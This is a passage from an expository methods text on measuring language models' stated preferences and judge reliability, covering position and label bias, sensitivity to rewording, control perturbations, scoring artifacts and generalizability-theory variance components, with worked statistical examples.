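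*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4.6. When shown only the four answers, the model chose the first slot 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. How often it chose the last slot did depend on the labels, ranging from 31% with digits to 48% with Cyrillic letters. This test does not fully separate position bias from label bias, because "A" and "1" each come first in their series, and a model that avoided the first label of any series would give the same results. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses this by giving each item a random identifier. *ABCD* (2026) instead uses nonsense questions, so that no option is better on content, and reports steadier results when all options have the same kind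 of label.

The legal study also extends the two-order design to four slots, putting the correct answer in each slot in turn. If a model ignores content, its accuracy for each slot is the rate at which it picks that slot, so the four accuracies must add up to 1 no matter how strongly it favors some slots. Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the answer in the first slot and 65% with it in the last, but its accuracies added up to 1.43, so it was also using the options' content. GPT-5.6 showed little preference for any slot and had a sum of 2.01. Amazon's Nova Pro had a sum of 1.09, and chance could explain the difference from 1. With two options, the equivalent test is whether a + b differs from 1.

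Telling a model to disregard the order of the options does not reliably reduce its effect. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and asked it to be fair, the spread in accuracy rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. A similar notice made no difference in Brucks and Toubia's tests of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, a post by the Collective Intelligence Project, one such instruction lowered the share of A answers to 26.6% in a setup that had been more balanced without it.

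### Fragile Preferences

In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested whether position bias only breaks ties or can also override a preference. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B two tasks. In one, the model acted as a hiring manager and chose the stronger of two résumés. In the other, it chose the better of two colours for a child's room, a task that involved no names or genders that could complicate the result.

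The researchers sorted the options into four levels of quality and checked that the models preferred each level to the one below. Within a level, they chose pairs in which neither option won consistently, so the results describe choices between closely matched options. They later repeated the colour task with a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model chose the first colour, at a temperature of 1.

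| Quality of both colours | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 98 | 73 | 72 | 91 |
| Fair | 89 | 15 | 86 | 16 |
| Plain | 31 | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| Harsh | 21 | 15 | 16 | 2 |

All four models favoured the first slot when both colours were good and the second when both were bad, though they switched at different levels of quality. The pattern was the same for résumés. The three smaller models chose the first of the two best résumés 63% to 100% of the time, and almost always chose the second of the two weakest.

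A single figure for a model's position bias can therefore be badly wrong. GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 60% of the time on average, which doesn't match its rate at any of the four levels. Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction that estimates a model's bias on a small sample of questions and removes it from the rest. The shift is a problem for this method too, because an estimate from good options would make the bias worse for bad ones.

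Position also affected the choice more than gender did. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man's résumé with a woman's at a temperature of 0, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time.

To separate broken ties from overridden preferences, Yin and colleagues compared each model's choices at two temperatures.

| Class of preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1, averaged over both orders |
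|---|---|---|
| Robust | Same option in both orders | That option wins more than half |
| Fragile | Same slot in both orders | One option wins more than half |
| Indifferent | Same slot in both orders | Each option wins half |

The method works because a strong pull toward one slot can hide a weaker preference between the options at a temperature of 0, and sampling at a temperature of 1 reveals it. In practice, a fragile preference can be hard to distinguish from indifference. The researchers ran 600 trials per pair, which gives a standard error of about 0.02, so a 51 to 49 preference would look like indifference.

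In the colour task, every model chose the same slot at least 98% of the time at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, eight of the 12 colour pairs and five of the 12 résumé pairs showed a statistically significant preference. Five of the eight colour preferences were slight, no wider than 56 to 44.

The clearer cases resemble the mixed model in the first table. Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time, and chose whichever colour came second about 80% of the time. These figures imply that it chose Pale Linen in roughly 34% of trials when that colour came first and 94% when it came second. At a temperature of 0 it nearly always chose the second colour, so it usually chose Oyster when Oyster came second, despite its overall preference for Pale Linen.

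Yin and colleagues describe this as choosing a strictly inferior option. They judge which option is inferior by the model's own preference at a temperature of 1, which never exceeded 66 to 34 in these pairs. Nobody established independently that Pale Linen is the better colour for a child's room, or that the winning résumés were stronger.

### Position bias in 2026 models

Newer models still show position bias, but its size depends heavily on the task. @LechMazur (2026) announced a benchmark in April in which models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. The median model reversed its verdict in 45% of "decisive case pairs", and GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. Random choices would reverse about half the verdicts, so the median rate could reflect either bias or inconsistency, but GPT-5.4's rate suggests that it favours one position. *Judging the Judges*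 (2024) found that earlier judge models gave highly consistent verdicts when they repeated the same comparison, so chance could not explain their position bias.

The effect is much smaller when one answer is correct. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answers to MMLU's general knowledge questions in each of the four slots in turn, at a temperature of 0. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst slots on the English questions.

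| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer | Direct answer after five worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Extended reasoning nearly removed the gap in DeepSeek-V3.2, but the gap returned in strong models under other conditions. For example, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions, even when it answered step by step. A small gap in English therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap in other languages.

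The results on the two benchmarks probably differ more because of the options than because of the models. Two light edits of the same story give a judge little reason to prefer either one, whereas a strong model can usually pick the correct answer to an MMLU question.

### Does a fixed letter mean indifference?

If order matters most when the options are close, a model that picks the same letter in both orders may simply have no preference. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. When the letter stayed the same in both orders, it tended to be A for GPT-4o and B for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompt allowed only A or B, so the researchers suggest that a model with no preference falls back on one letter.

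Part of their evidence comes from prediction. They gave each outcome a utility, a score for how much the model values it, with some random spread. They fitted these scores to some of the model's choices and used them to predict others. If the model picks the same letter in both orders, averaging over the orders gives a 50–50 tie. Averaging this way made the predictions markedly more accurate across a wide range of models.

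They also give an example in which GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money. It chose the car over $1,000 in both orders, and it chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000. At $3,000 it answered A both times, whichever option A stood for. It gave the same letter in both orders only at this middle sum, where indifference would be expected.

Both findings also fit a model that has a preference at $3,000 that the letter overrides. Suppose that the letter A adds 2 points to an option's score, that the model always picks the higher score, and that it values the car 1 point more than $3,000, 3 points more than $1,000 and 3 points less than $10,000. At $3,000 the letter outweighs the 1-point difference, so the model answers A in both orders. At the other two sums the 3-point difference outweighs the letter, so the model picks the same option in both orders. This model would give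 all six of GPT-4o's answers without being indifferent at any of the three sums. Averaging over orders would improve predictions for this model too, because it cancels the letter's constant effect whether or not the model has a preference.

Yin and colleagues' results are evidence against indifference as a complete explanation of slot-based answers. For several of their colour pairs, the answers followed the slot at a temperature of 0 but showed a clear preference at 1. A split of 64 to 36 is harder to dismiss as a near tie than one of 54 to 46, which could fairly be called that. The fixed answer also moved from the first slot to the second as the options got worse, and there is no obvious reason for that if it was only a placeholder for a lack of preference.

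Won and colleagues also gave models more room to reason. When Opus 4.8 ran through Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, its most frequent choice was the same letter in both orders on 61% of dilemmas. This fell to 39% through the ordinary API and 22% with reasoning switched on. Its choices also became more one-sided. On an index from 0 for even splits to 1 for unanimous choices, it rose from 0.34 to 0.66 with the change of interface, then stayed about level at 0.64 with reasoning on. A truly indifferent model should have kept splitting its choices evenly. But reasoning can create a preference as well as reveal one, and the index rose before the researchers turned reasoning on. They do not treat the later figures as the model's true values.

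A model's accuracy can depend on the order of the options even if order never affects its answers to questions it can solve. A model that could solve 92% of the questions and chose A for the rest would score 100% with the right answer at A and 92% with it elsewhere. That 8-point gap, about the size of DeepSeek-V4's, would come entirely from questions the model couldn't solve.

To separate the two readings, a researcher could take the pairs for which a model picks the same letter in both orders and test them again without forcing a choice. The researcher could ask the model to score each option alone, or offer "equal" as a third answer and vary its label and position. If the model picks that letter because it is indifferent, the scores should tie and the model should answer "equal". If order is overriding a preference, the model should name the same option as better in both orders.

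Parts of this test already exist. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added "Equal" and "Depends" as options in a set of moral dilemmas and reported how often models chose them, but it didn't test pairs for which a model picks the same letter in either order. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) scored options one at a time on questions with 20 choices, and found that order mostly affected which of the model's few highest-ranked options it chose. This suggests that order acts as a tie-breaker, though the highest-ranked options may not be tied.

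A researcher could test this more sharply with the car example by raising the sum in small steps from $1,000 to $10,000, reading the token probabilities in both orders and averaging the log-odds. If the model is indifferent, the average should stay at zero across the range of sums where it answers A in both orders. If its bias toward the letter A is overriding a preference, the average should climb steadily through that range and cross zero at a single sum.

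## Rewording the question

Unlike swapping two texts, rewording changes the words of the prompt, so every paraphrase test assumes that the old and new wordings are semantically equivalent, meaning that the right answer to one is always the right answer to the other. If they aren't, a model that changes its answer may be answering two different questions.

One can test the premise by looking for a case in which a careful person could say yes to one wording and no to the other. "Should I go to the party?" and "Is it permissible to go to the party?" fail this test, because people are free to attend parties they have good reason to skip. Anything a person should do is permissible, but a person need not do everything that is permissible. A model that says yes to "permissible" more often than to "should" is therefore consistent, and only the opposite pattern would be a contradiction.

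### Should I pull the lever?

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that sends it towards one person instead. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that a reasoning model from OpenAI favoured saving the larger number more often than GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first. In March 2026, Himmelreich repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 (*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, 2026). The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, and included the question "Should I pull the lever?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Himmelreich put this wording and three others to each model 100 times. The table gives the percentage of yes answers.

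| Wording | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14 | 88 | 100 | 94 |
| Scenario described in full | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| "Is it morally permissible...?" | 99 | 100 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-4o's 100 responses to the original wording consisted of 14 yeses, 17 noes, 21 refusals and 48 unclear answers. Most of the 85-point gap between "should" and "permissible" therefore comes from non-answers that turned into yeses. A researcher who counted only the yeses would have mistaken refusals for a moral objection to pulling the lever.

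The refusals seem to occur only when the prompt both asks for advice and names a scenario without describing it. Himmelreich attributes them to the request for advice, but the version with the full description also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o said yes every time.

GPT-4o-mini consistently answered yes, but it also said yes to a version of the trolley question that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which suggests that it tends to say yes whatever the question. Rewording the question may not reveal this tendency, just as it may not reveal a tendency to choose the first slot.

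In the related footbridge dilemma, saving the group means pushing someone off a bridge. GPT-4o-mini said yes to "Should I push?" at most 7% of the time in any version, but called pushing permissible 92% of the time. A person could hold both views, so this gap is weak evidence of inconsistency. With the original wording, the reasoning model o3-mini said yes 2% of the time and refused 86% of the time. When the prompt described the scenario, it said yes 71% of the time. The question and the dilemma are the same in both prompts, so this is better evidence that wording affects the answer.

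Himmelreich also found by accident that GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the original trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the model version had not changed. The drop is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. Alternating between the wordings, as described earlier, guards against mistaking such drift for an effect of wording.

### Checking that two wordings match

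Researchers can check whether two wordings mean the same thing by asking people to compare them, by scoring their similarity with software, or by having people answer under each wording. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) used all three methods on rewordings of judging instructions that Claude 3 Opus had written. Annotators rated how far each pair of instructions required the same task, and the average was 76 out of 100. A program that compares meanings gave the pairs an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1. Ten people rated answers under the reworded instructions, and their verdicts varied less than the models' did.

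The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two wordings produce the same yes-or-no answer on 80% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.30 / 0.50, or 0.60. Five model judges had a kappa of 0.89 when they received identical prompts at a temperature near zero. When the prompts were reworded, kappa fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or to an average of 0.40 according to its main table. Either drop is much larger than in earlier research on people, where rewording the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72.

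However, a rating of 76 out of 100 still allows real differences in meaning. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a response is "understandable" in one wording and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. A dense legal paragraph can be understandable without being easy, so a good judge might answer yes to the first and no to the second. Agreement on this quality was 0.15 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.60 for GPT-oss-120B, but these figures alone don't show how much of the disagreement was a correct response to a stricter question.

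Similarity scores did not predict how well judgments agreed across wordings. Their correlation with kappa was −0.11, which could be due to chance. The scores ranged only from about 0.92 to 0.95, so they were unlikely to predict much. They are better suited to screening out bad paraphrases than to confirming good ones.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of how judges react to rewording, added an automatic audit. It checks that both wordings allow the same set of answers, that "yes" means the same thing in each, that both use the vocabulary of the task, and that they are not near-copies. The check on "yes" is needed because an instruction in an earlier version of the benchmark reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated disagreement for every judge. If all models seem equally unstable under some rewording, the rewording itself is the first thing to check.

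The audit cannot show that two instructions call for the same judgment. The instructions in a pair differ by up to 3.7 school grades in reading difficulty, and a model may not treat "factually correct" as meaning quite the same as "accurate". Bellibatlu and colleagues printed all 20 instructions so that readers can judge for themselves, but did not have independent raters score the pairs.

### Choosing the wordings

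A researcher who picks a few wordings by hand may pick ones that produce similar answers, or ones that produce conflicting answers. It is safer to list the features that could vary, such as the verb, the length and how the prompt requests an answer, and then draw combinations at random before seeing any results. Another option is to use every combination. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had models rate the possible actions in moral dilemmas under 24 combinations of scale, scale direction, wording and whether the prompt asked about the good or the bad end of the scale.

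A random sample of wordings still depends on the list it is drawn from. In the trolley experiment, GPT-4o answers yes 57% of the time when averaged over the four wordings, but 71% when the version that says "No or Yes" is left out. Neither figure is the true average, because nobody knows how often people would use each wording. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* that the analyst has to choose the distribution of wordings, and that different choices can lead to different results. A related problem is that rewordings written by a model may be more polished and more alike than the questions people type.

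The number of wordings also limits precision. Suppose the share of yes answers varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average is then at least 0.15 / √3, or 0.087, for three randomly drawn wordings, and at least 0.047 for ten. Asking each of the ten a thousand times would not reduce the error below that minimum, so a researcher with a fixed budget usually learns more from new wordings than from extra repeats.

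### Uncertainty within and between wordings

Averaging over wordings discards useful information. A model that splits its answers evenly under every wording has the same 50% yes rate as one that always answers yes to half the wordings and always no to the other half. Scherrer and colleagues introduced a way to tell these cases apart using entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits for unanimous answers to 1 bit for an even split.

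For each wording w, let p_w be the model's answer distribution and H(p_w) its entropy. Let p̄ be the average of the distributions over k wordings. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_w) + average of KL(p_w, p̄)

where KL is the divergence defined earlier, here with logarithms to base 2. The left side is the total uncertainty. The average of H(p_w) is the uncertainty within wordings, which remains when the wording is fixed. The average divergence is the uncertainty between wordings, and it is zero only if the wording makes no difference.

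| Yes, half the wordings | Yes, other half | Average | Total (bits) | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

In the top row, all the uncertainty is within wordings, so a researcher who used any one of them would correctly report an even split. In the second row, all the uncertainty is between wordings, so a researcher who repeated one prompt would get the same answer every time, while a colleague who repeated another would always get the opposite answer.

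In the last row, the answers split 90 to 10 under one wording, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and evenly under the other, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The average within wordings is therefore 0.73 bits. The pooled answers split 70 to 30, which has an entropy of 0.88 bits, so the difference of 0.15 bits is due to wording. This looks small for a change of 40 percentage points, so it helps to report the split for each wording beside the entropies.

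Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models on 687 moral scenarios with an obvious answer and 680 without one. They used three question templates and presented the two actions in both orders, which made six forms of each question. The variation they measured between forms therefore includes position bias as well as the effect of wording.

Several of the smallest models were unexpectedly uncertain about the obvious scenarios, but for different reasons. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were mostly certain under each form of the question but changed their answers between forms. Small models from Google and BigScience were more consistent between forms but uncertain within each one. Pooling the answers across forms would have hidden this difference.

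Small samples exaggerate the part between wordings, because a model's answers to two equivalent prompts will differ somewhat by chance. The study drew five answers per form for the obvious scenarios and ten for the others. With six forms, a model that always gave either of two answers with equal probability would appear to have about 0.14 bits between forms with five answers each, and about 0.06 with ten. This error alone would rarely push a model past the study's threshold for inconsistency, 0.4 bits, but it could easily produce a value like the 0.15 in the table.

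Refusals can also distort the split. Scherrer and colleagues left out invalid answers and recorded an even split if a wording produced no valid answers. A model that always refused one wording would so look undecided about it. Counting refusals as a third kind of answer, as Himmelreich did, avoids this problem.

### Control perturbations

If a model's answers change whenever anything in the prompt changes, a shift after one particular rewording is weak evidence that this rewording has an effect of its own. Researchers can check for this by also making changes that should have no effect, called control perturbations.

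Tjuatja and colleagues introduced this design for survey questions in 2023. In an experiment that *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises, they gave nine models 2,578 pairs of questions and drew 50 answers to each question. They used five kinds of change known to bias people, such as reordering the answers or inviting agreement with a statement, and three controls that do not bias people, such as typing errors.

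All nine models also changed their answers under the controls. A shift therefore counts as a specific bias only if it exceeds the shift under the controls. If a leading question raises agreement by 12 percentage points and typing errors raise it by 9, only 3 points can be attributed to the leading question. By this standard, the models generally did not show human-like biases. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to the changes that bias people and more sensitive to the controls.

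Averaging the shifts with their signs helps separate bias from chance, because chance shifts cancel over many questions and a bias that always pushes the same way does not. With 50 answers to each version and shares near one half, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 10 points, so if a researcher averages only the sizes of the shifts, chance alone will produce an average of about 8 points.

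*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) questions whether one of the five changes fairly tested acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Tjuatja and colleagues tested it on 176 questions, some of which used phrases like "wouldn't you agree". This wording adds a negative as well as a suggestion, and negatives themselves affect people's answers. A follow-up with 37,975 question variations found that models leaned towards "No" in English, the opposite of the human tendency.

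Later studies extended the design. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) applied ten changes to questions from the World Values Survey in over 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models, and did report human-like biases. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared paraphrases with spelling mistakes in four families of open models at temperature 0, measuring the share of versions that gave the most common answer. On factual questions the share was 93.8% for both, so paraphrasing had no more effect than a typo. On questions about opinions and values it was 88.8% for paraphrases and 91.7% for spelling mistakes, so rewording lowered the share by about three points more than spelling mistakes did.

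The simplest control is to repeat the question without rewording it. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave a judge each item with one instruction, repeated that instruction, and then used a different one. They subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings. The table shows four of their 25 judges on one task, rating how coherent a summary is on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Judge | Same wording twice | Two wordings | Difference |
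|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.668 | −0.332 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.916 | 0.736 | −0.180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.902 | 0.840 | −0.062 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.670 | 0.616 | −0.054 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash shows the smallest loss of agreement but is the least stable of the four judges under rewording. Its answers to identical prompts already differ so often that rewording can reduce agreement only a little further. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret the loss when agreement on repeats is below 0.90.

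Among the judges that passed that bar, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 percentage points on this task, 5.7 on judging whether a statement is true, 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses, and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. Models from one company tend to share weaknesses, and after allowing for that, only the two largest drops were clearly above the 2-point threshold the researchers had set for a meaningful drop.

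A control also has to use the same settings as the test. When Subasic and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7, kappa on identical prompts was 0.39, about the same as the average in their table for reworded prompts near temperature zero. A researcher who compared wordings at 0.7 without repeating any of them could have mistaken sampling noise for an effect of the wording.

### When format matters more than nationality

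Controls show whether a shift is specific to one change, but not whether it is large enough to matter. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared shifts in models' survey answers with the differences between countries that such surveys are meant to detect. They took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered and gave them to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then reversed the answer scale, or asked for an answer's full text instead of its number.

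On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the four-point scale used. The format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that standard deviation. Two studies using different formats could therefore place the same model nearer to different countries.

However, a standard deviation measures distance from the average country. Two countries picked at random typically differ by √2 times as much, or about 0.16, so a format effect just above 0.114 is still smaller than that difference.

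Khan and colleagues also had the models choose between cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They varied the number of points on the rating scale, whether the model rated the letters separately or together, whether it had to give reasons, and whether it acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The length of the scale had small but statistically significant effects on five of the six cultural dimensions tested. Asking for reasons significantly affected only three, but the effects were much larger, and the largest was on long-term versus short-term thinking. A later section describes a separate test in which they added a neutral option to choices between human lives.

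Some of these changes preserve the question better than others. Replacing a five-point scale with a six-point scale does not change the opinion being requested. But a hiring manager and a career coach might sensibly value different things in a letter, so a difference in judgment between the two roles is not clearly an error. Giving reasons may improve a judgment as well as disturb it.

Huang's results on newer models also point to the response format. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's position on a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent rating questions, after allowing for sampling noise. Format effects in yes-or-no questions reached 0.9. Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it. These decisions had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, so the models had fairly stable positions that the yes-or-no format had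 obscured.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Some apparent sensitivity to wording may come from the way researchers score the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Flaw or Artifact?* for benchmarks with correct answers. In many studies, researchers score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the option letters as the next token and taking the highest as the answer, without reading the model's reply. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "The answer is", all the letters are unlikely at that point, and which one ranks highest may mean little. In other studies, researchers search the reply for a fixed pattern, and a right answer is marked wrong if the model phrases it differently.

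The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored the replies by such rules and with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when the researchers compared letter probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using the judge also made the rankings of four open models much more consistent across templates, with an average correlation between rankings of 0.92 instead of 0.30. On mathematics problems, where the rules could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

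This is strong evidence against studies that rely on letter probabilities. It also weakens an explanation of the sensitivity proposed in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026). Liu and Chu compared a model's internal states for prompts with the same meaning and found that the states moved further apart through the model's layers. They derived a limit on how much a rewording can change the logarithm of an answer's probability. This limit is roughly the distance between the two states multiplied by the model's sensitivity at that point. But a high limit permits a large change without causing one. Liu and Chu also tested models of at most four billion parameters and, on multiple-choice questions, measured the probability of the correct option as the next token, which is the kind of measure that Hua and colleagues criticise.

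A model's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. Suppose a model misses questions 1 to 10 out of 100 under one wording and questions 11 to 20 under another. It scores 90% both times, but 20 of its answers have changed between right and wrong. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and found that the model was right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions. They regard this figure as high, but it also means that the template changed the result for about a quarter of the questions, and for nearly half of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA. Rigid scoring cannot explain those changes, because people had read the answers.

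The objection also doesn't cover probes without a correct answer, where the aim is to learn which answer the model gives rather than measure its accuracy. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that a model judge may itself be sensitive to wording. Rewording changed their judges' verdicts even though the judges chose from a small, fixed set of labels, which left few alternative phrasings for a rigid scoring rule to miss.

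Subasic and colleagues tested how rewording a judge's instructions affects its rankings of four models, keeping the models' answers fixed. When the judge checked answers to reading questions against the correct answers, much as Hua and colleagues' judge did, 43% of rank positions changed between wordings, and the top place often went to a different model. In one set of everyday dialogues, no position changed. Each ranking used samples of 100 answers, so some of the models that changed places may have been nearly tied.

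## Splitting the variation into its sources

Reordering and rewording each change one feature of a prompt and hold the rest fixed. But the wording, the order of the options, the choice of judge and random sampling can all affect the same answer. To find out which matters most, researchers can use generalizability theory, in which they vary several of these conditions at once and estimate how much each adds to the total variance. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in 1963 for tests of people, and researchers now apply it to language models.

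### Shared shifts and reversals

A researcher first chooses the object of measurement, the things the scores are meant to distinguish, such as essays of different quality. The facets are the conditions that could vary without changing the question of interest. These are the wording, the order of the options, the judge, and the run, which is one of several identical calls.

A crossed design pairs every essay with every condition, as when three judges each grade all the essays. If each essay has its own judge, the judges are nested within the essays, and a low grade could come from a weak essay or a harsh judge. Runs are nested within wordings, because the third run under one wording doesn't correspond to the third run under another.

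A crossed design separates a facet's main effect, which is a shift that all items share, from its interaction with the items, which is a shift that differs from item to item. Suppose a judge grades three essays under one wording and then under a second. The table shows how the second wording would change the grades if it had only a main effect or only an interaction.

| | First wording | Second wording, main effect | Second wording, interaction |
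|---|---|---|---|
| Essay P | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Essay Q | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Essay R | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The main effect raises every essay's score by one point without changing the ranking. The interaction keeps the average at 3 but reverses the ranking, so a researcher who compared only the averages would miss it. Each main effect and each interaction has its own variance component, which is the variance it adds to a single score.

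In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) used this distinction to separate a model's general rating habits from its judgments of particular words. Ten open models each rated over 100,000 words five times on 14 scales, such as how positive or concrete a word is. A model that rates every word high has a main effect, which Kriegmair and Wulff call bias. The interaction between model and word made up an average of 16.9% of the variance across the scales, ranging from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with gender.

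Their analysis does not treat wording as a separate source of variation, so some of the interaction could be a reaction to the instructions for one scale. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because a model's deviations on the other 13 scales, which had different instructions, predicted its own deviations on the remaining scale better than they predicted other models' deviations.

### One hundred calls

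Suppose a researcher wants a model's average answer to one question. The wording has a variance component of 0.04 and the run has one of 0.09. With n_w wordings and n_r calls per wording,

error variance = 0.04 / n_w + 0.09 / (n_w × n_r)

Each component shrinks only with the number of separate draws from its own facet. The standard error is the square root of the total.

| Design | From wording | From runs | Error variance | Standard error |
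|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 calls | 0.0400 | 0.0009 | 0.0409 | 0.20 |
| 1 wording, 10,000 calls | 0.0400 | 0.00001 | 0.0400 | 0.20 |
| 10 wordings, 10 calls each | 0.0040 | 0.0009 | 0.0049 | 0.07 |
| 100 wordings, 1 call each | 0.0004 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 | 0.04 |

The first, third and fourth designs use the same number of calls, but spreading the calls over ten wordings cuts the standard error by almost two thirds. Repeating one wording 10,000 times barely reduces it, because every call contains the same wording effect.

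The researcher who used one wording wouldn't notice the problem, because the 100 calls vary only from run to run. The standard error calculated from their spread is 0.03, about a seventh of the real one. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors calculated in the usual way were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. More data made the problem worse in a simulation based on model judges' scores for pairs of chatbot answers, where the target was the average over three judges and five wordings. The 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonably good coverage with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed them around the average for that one judge and wording.

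Whether a wording effect counts as bias or noise depends on how far the researcher wants to generalize. If the researcher will only ever use one wording, its effect is constant and behaves like a bias. A researcher who wants to know how the model answers the question in general should treat that wording as one sample from many possible wordings, and averaging over new ones reduces its effect.

### Estimating the components

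A hundred wordings with one call each give the most precise average in the table but cannot show where the variation comes from. The answers would have a variance of about 0.13, which the data could not separate into 0.04 and 0.09. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect a single answer per prompt can mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt.

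With ten calls per wording, the averages for the wordings have an expected variance of 0.04 + 0.09/10 = 0.049. The researcher can estimate the 0.09 from the spread within each wording, then subtract a tenth of it to recover the 0.04. Skipping the subtraction would overstate the wording component by almost a quarter. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) suggests 20 to 30 responses for most combinations of task and prompt if researchers calculate the components this directly. With fewer responses, it recommends a statistical model that pulls extreme averages towards the overall average.

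The number of wordings also matters. Zhu simulated a judge that always gives the same answer to a given wording but changes its answers between wordings, so repeating one prompt would make it look perfectly reliable. Simulated studies with three wordings and 210 responses gave an average estimate of 0.177 for the wording component, close to the true value of 0.175. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.183, so any single study could have been badly wrong.

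Technical faults can also distort the estimates. Anand (*Ask Which, Not How Good*, 2026) had judges score the same answers three times and at first found that 99.8% of the repeats were identical. The service was returning stored copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look almost perfectly consistent.

Any source of variation left out of the analysis ends up in the remainder. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) estimated only main effects, and notes that its remainder therefore includes interactions and is not pure repeat noise. A researcher can also underestimate the noise by counting only the variance attributed to repeats. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of how stable models' reasoning is, attributes only 0.6% to 1.2% of the variance to repeats, but that component covers shifts that affect a whole run. If a model gets different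 questions right in each run, the changes cancel in the run's average and go into the unexplained remainder, which was about a quarter of the variance.

### Relative and absolute coefficients

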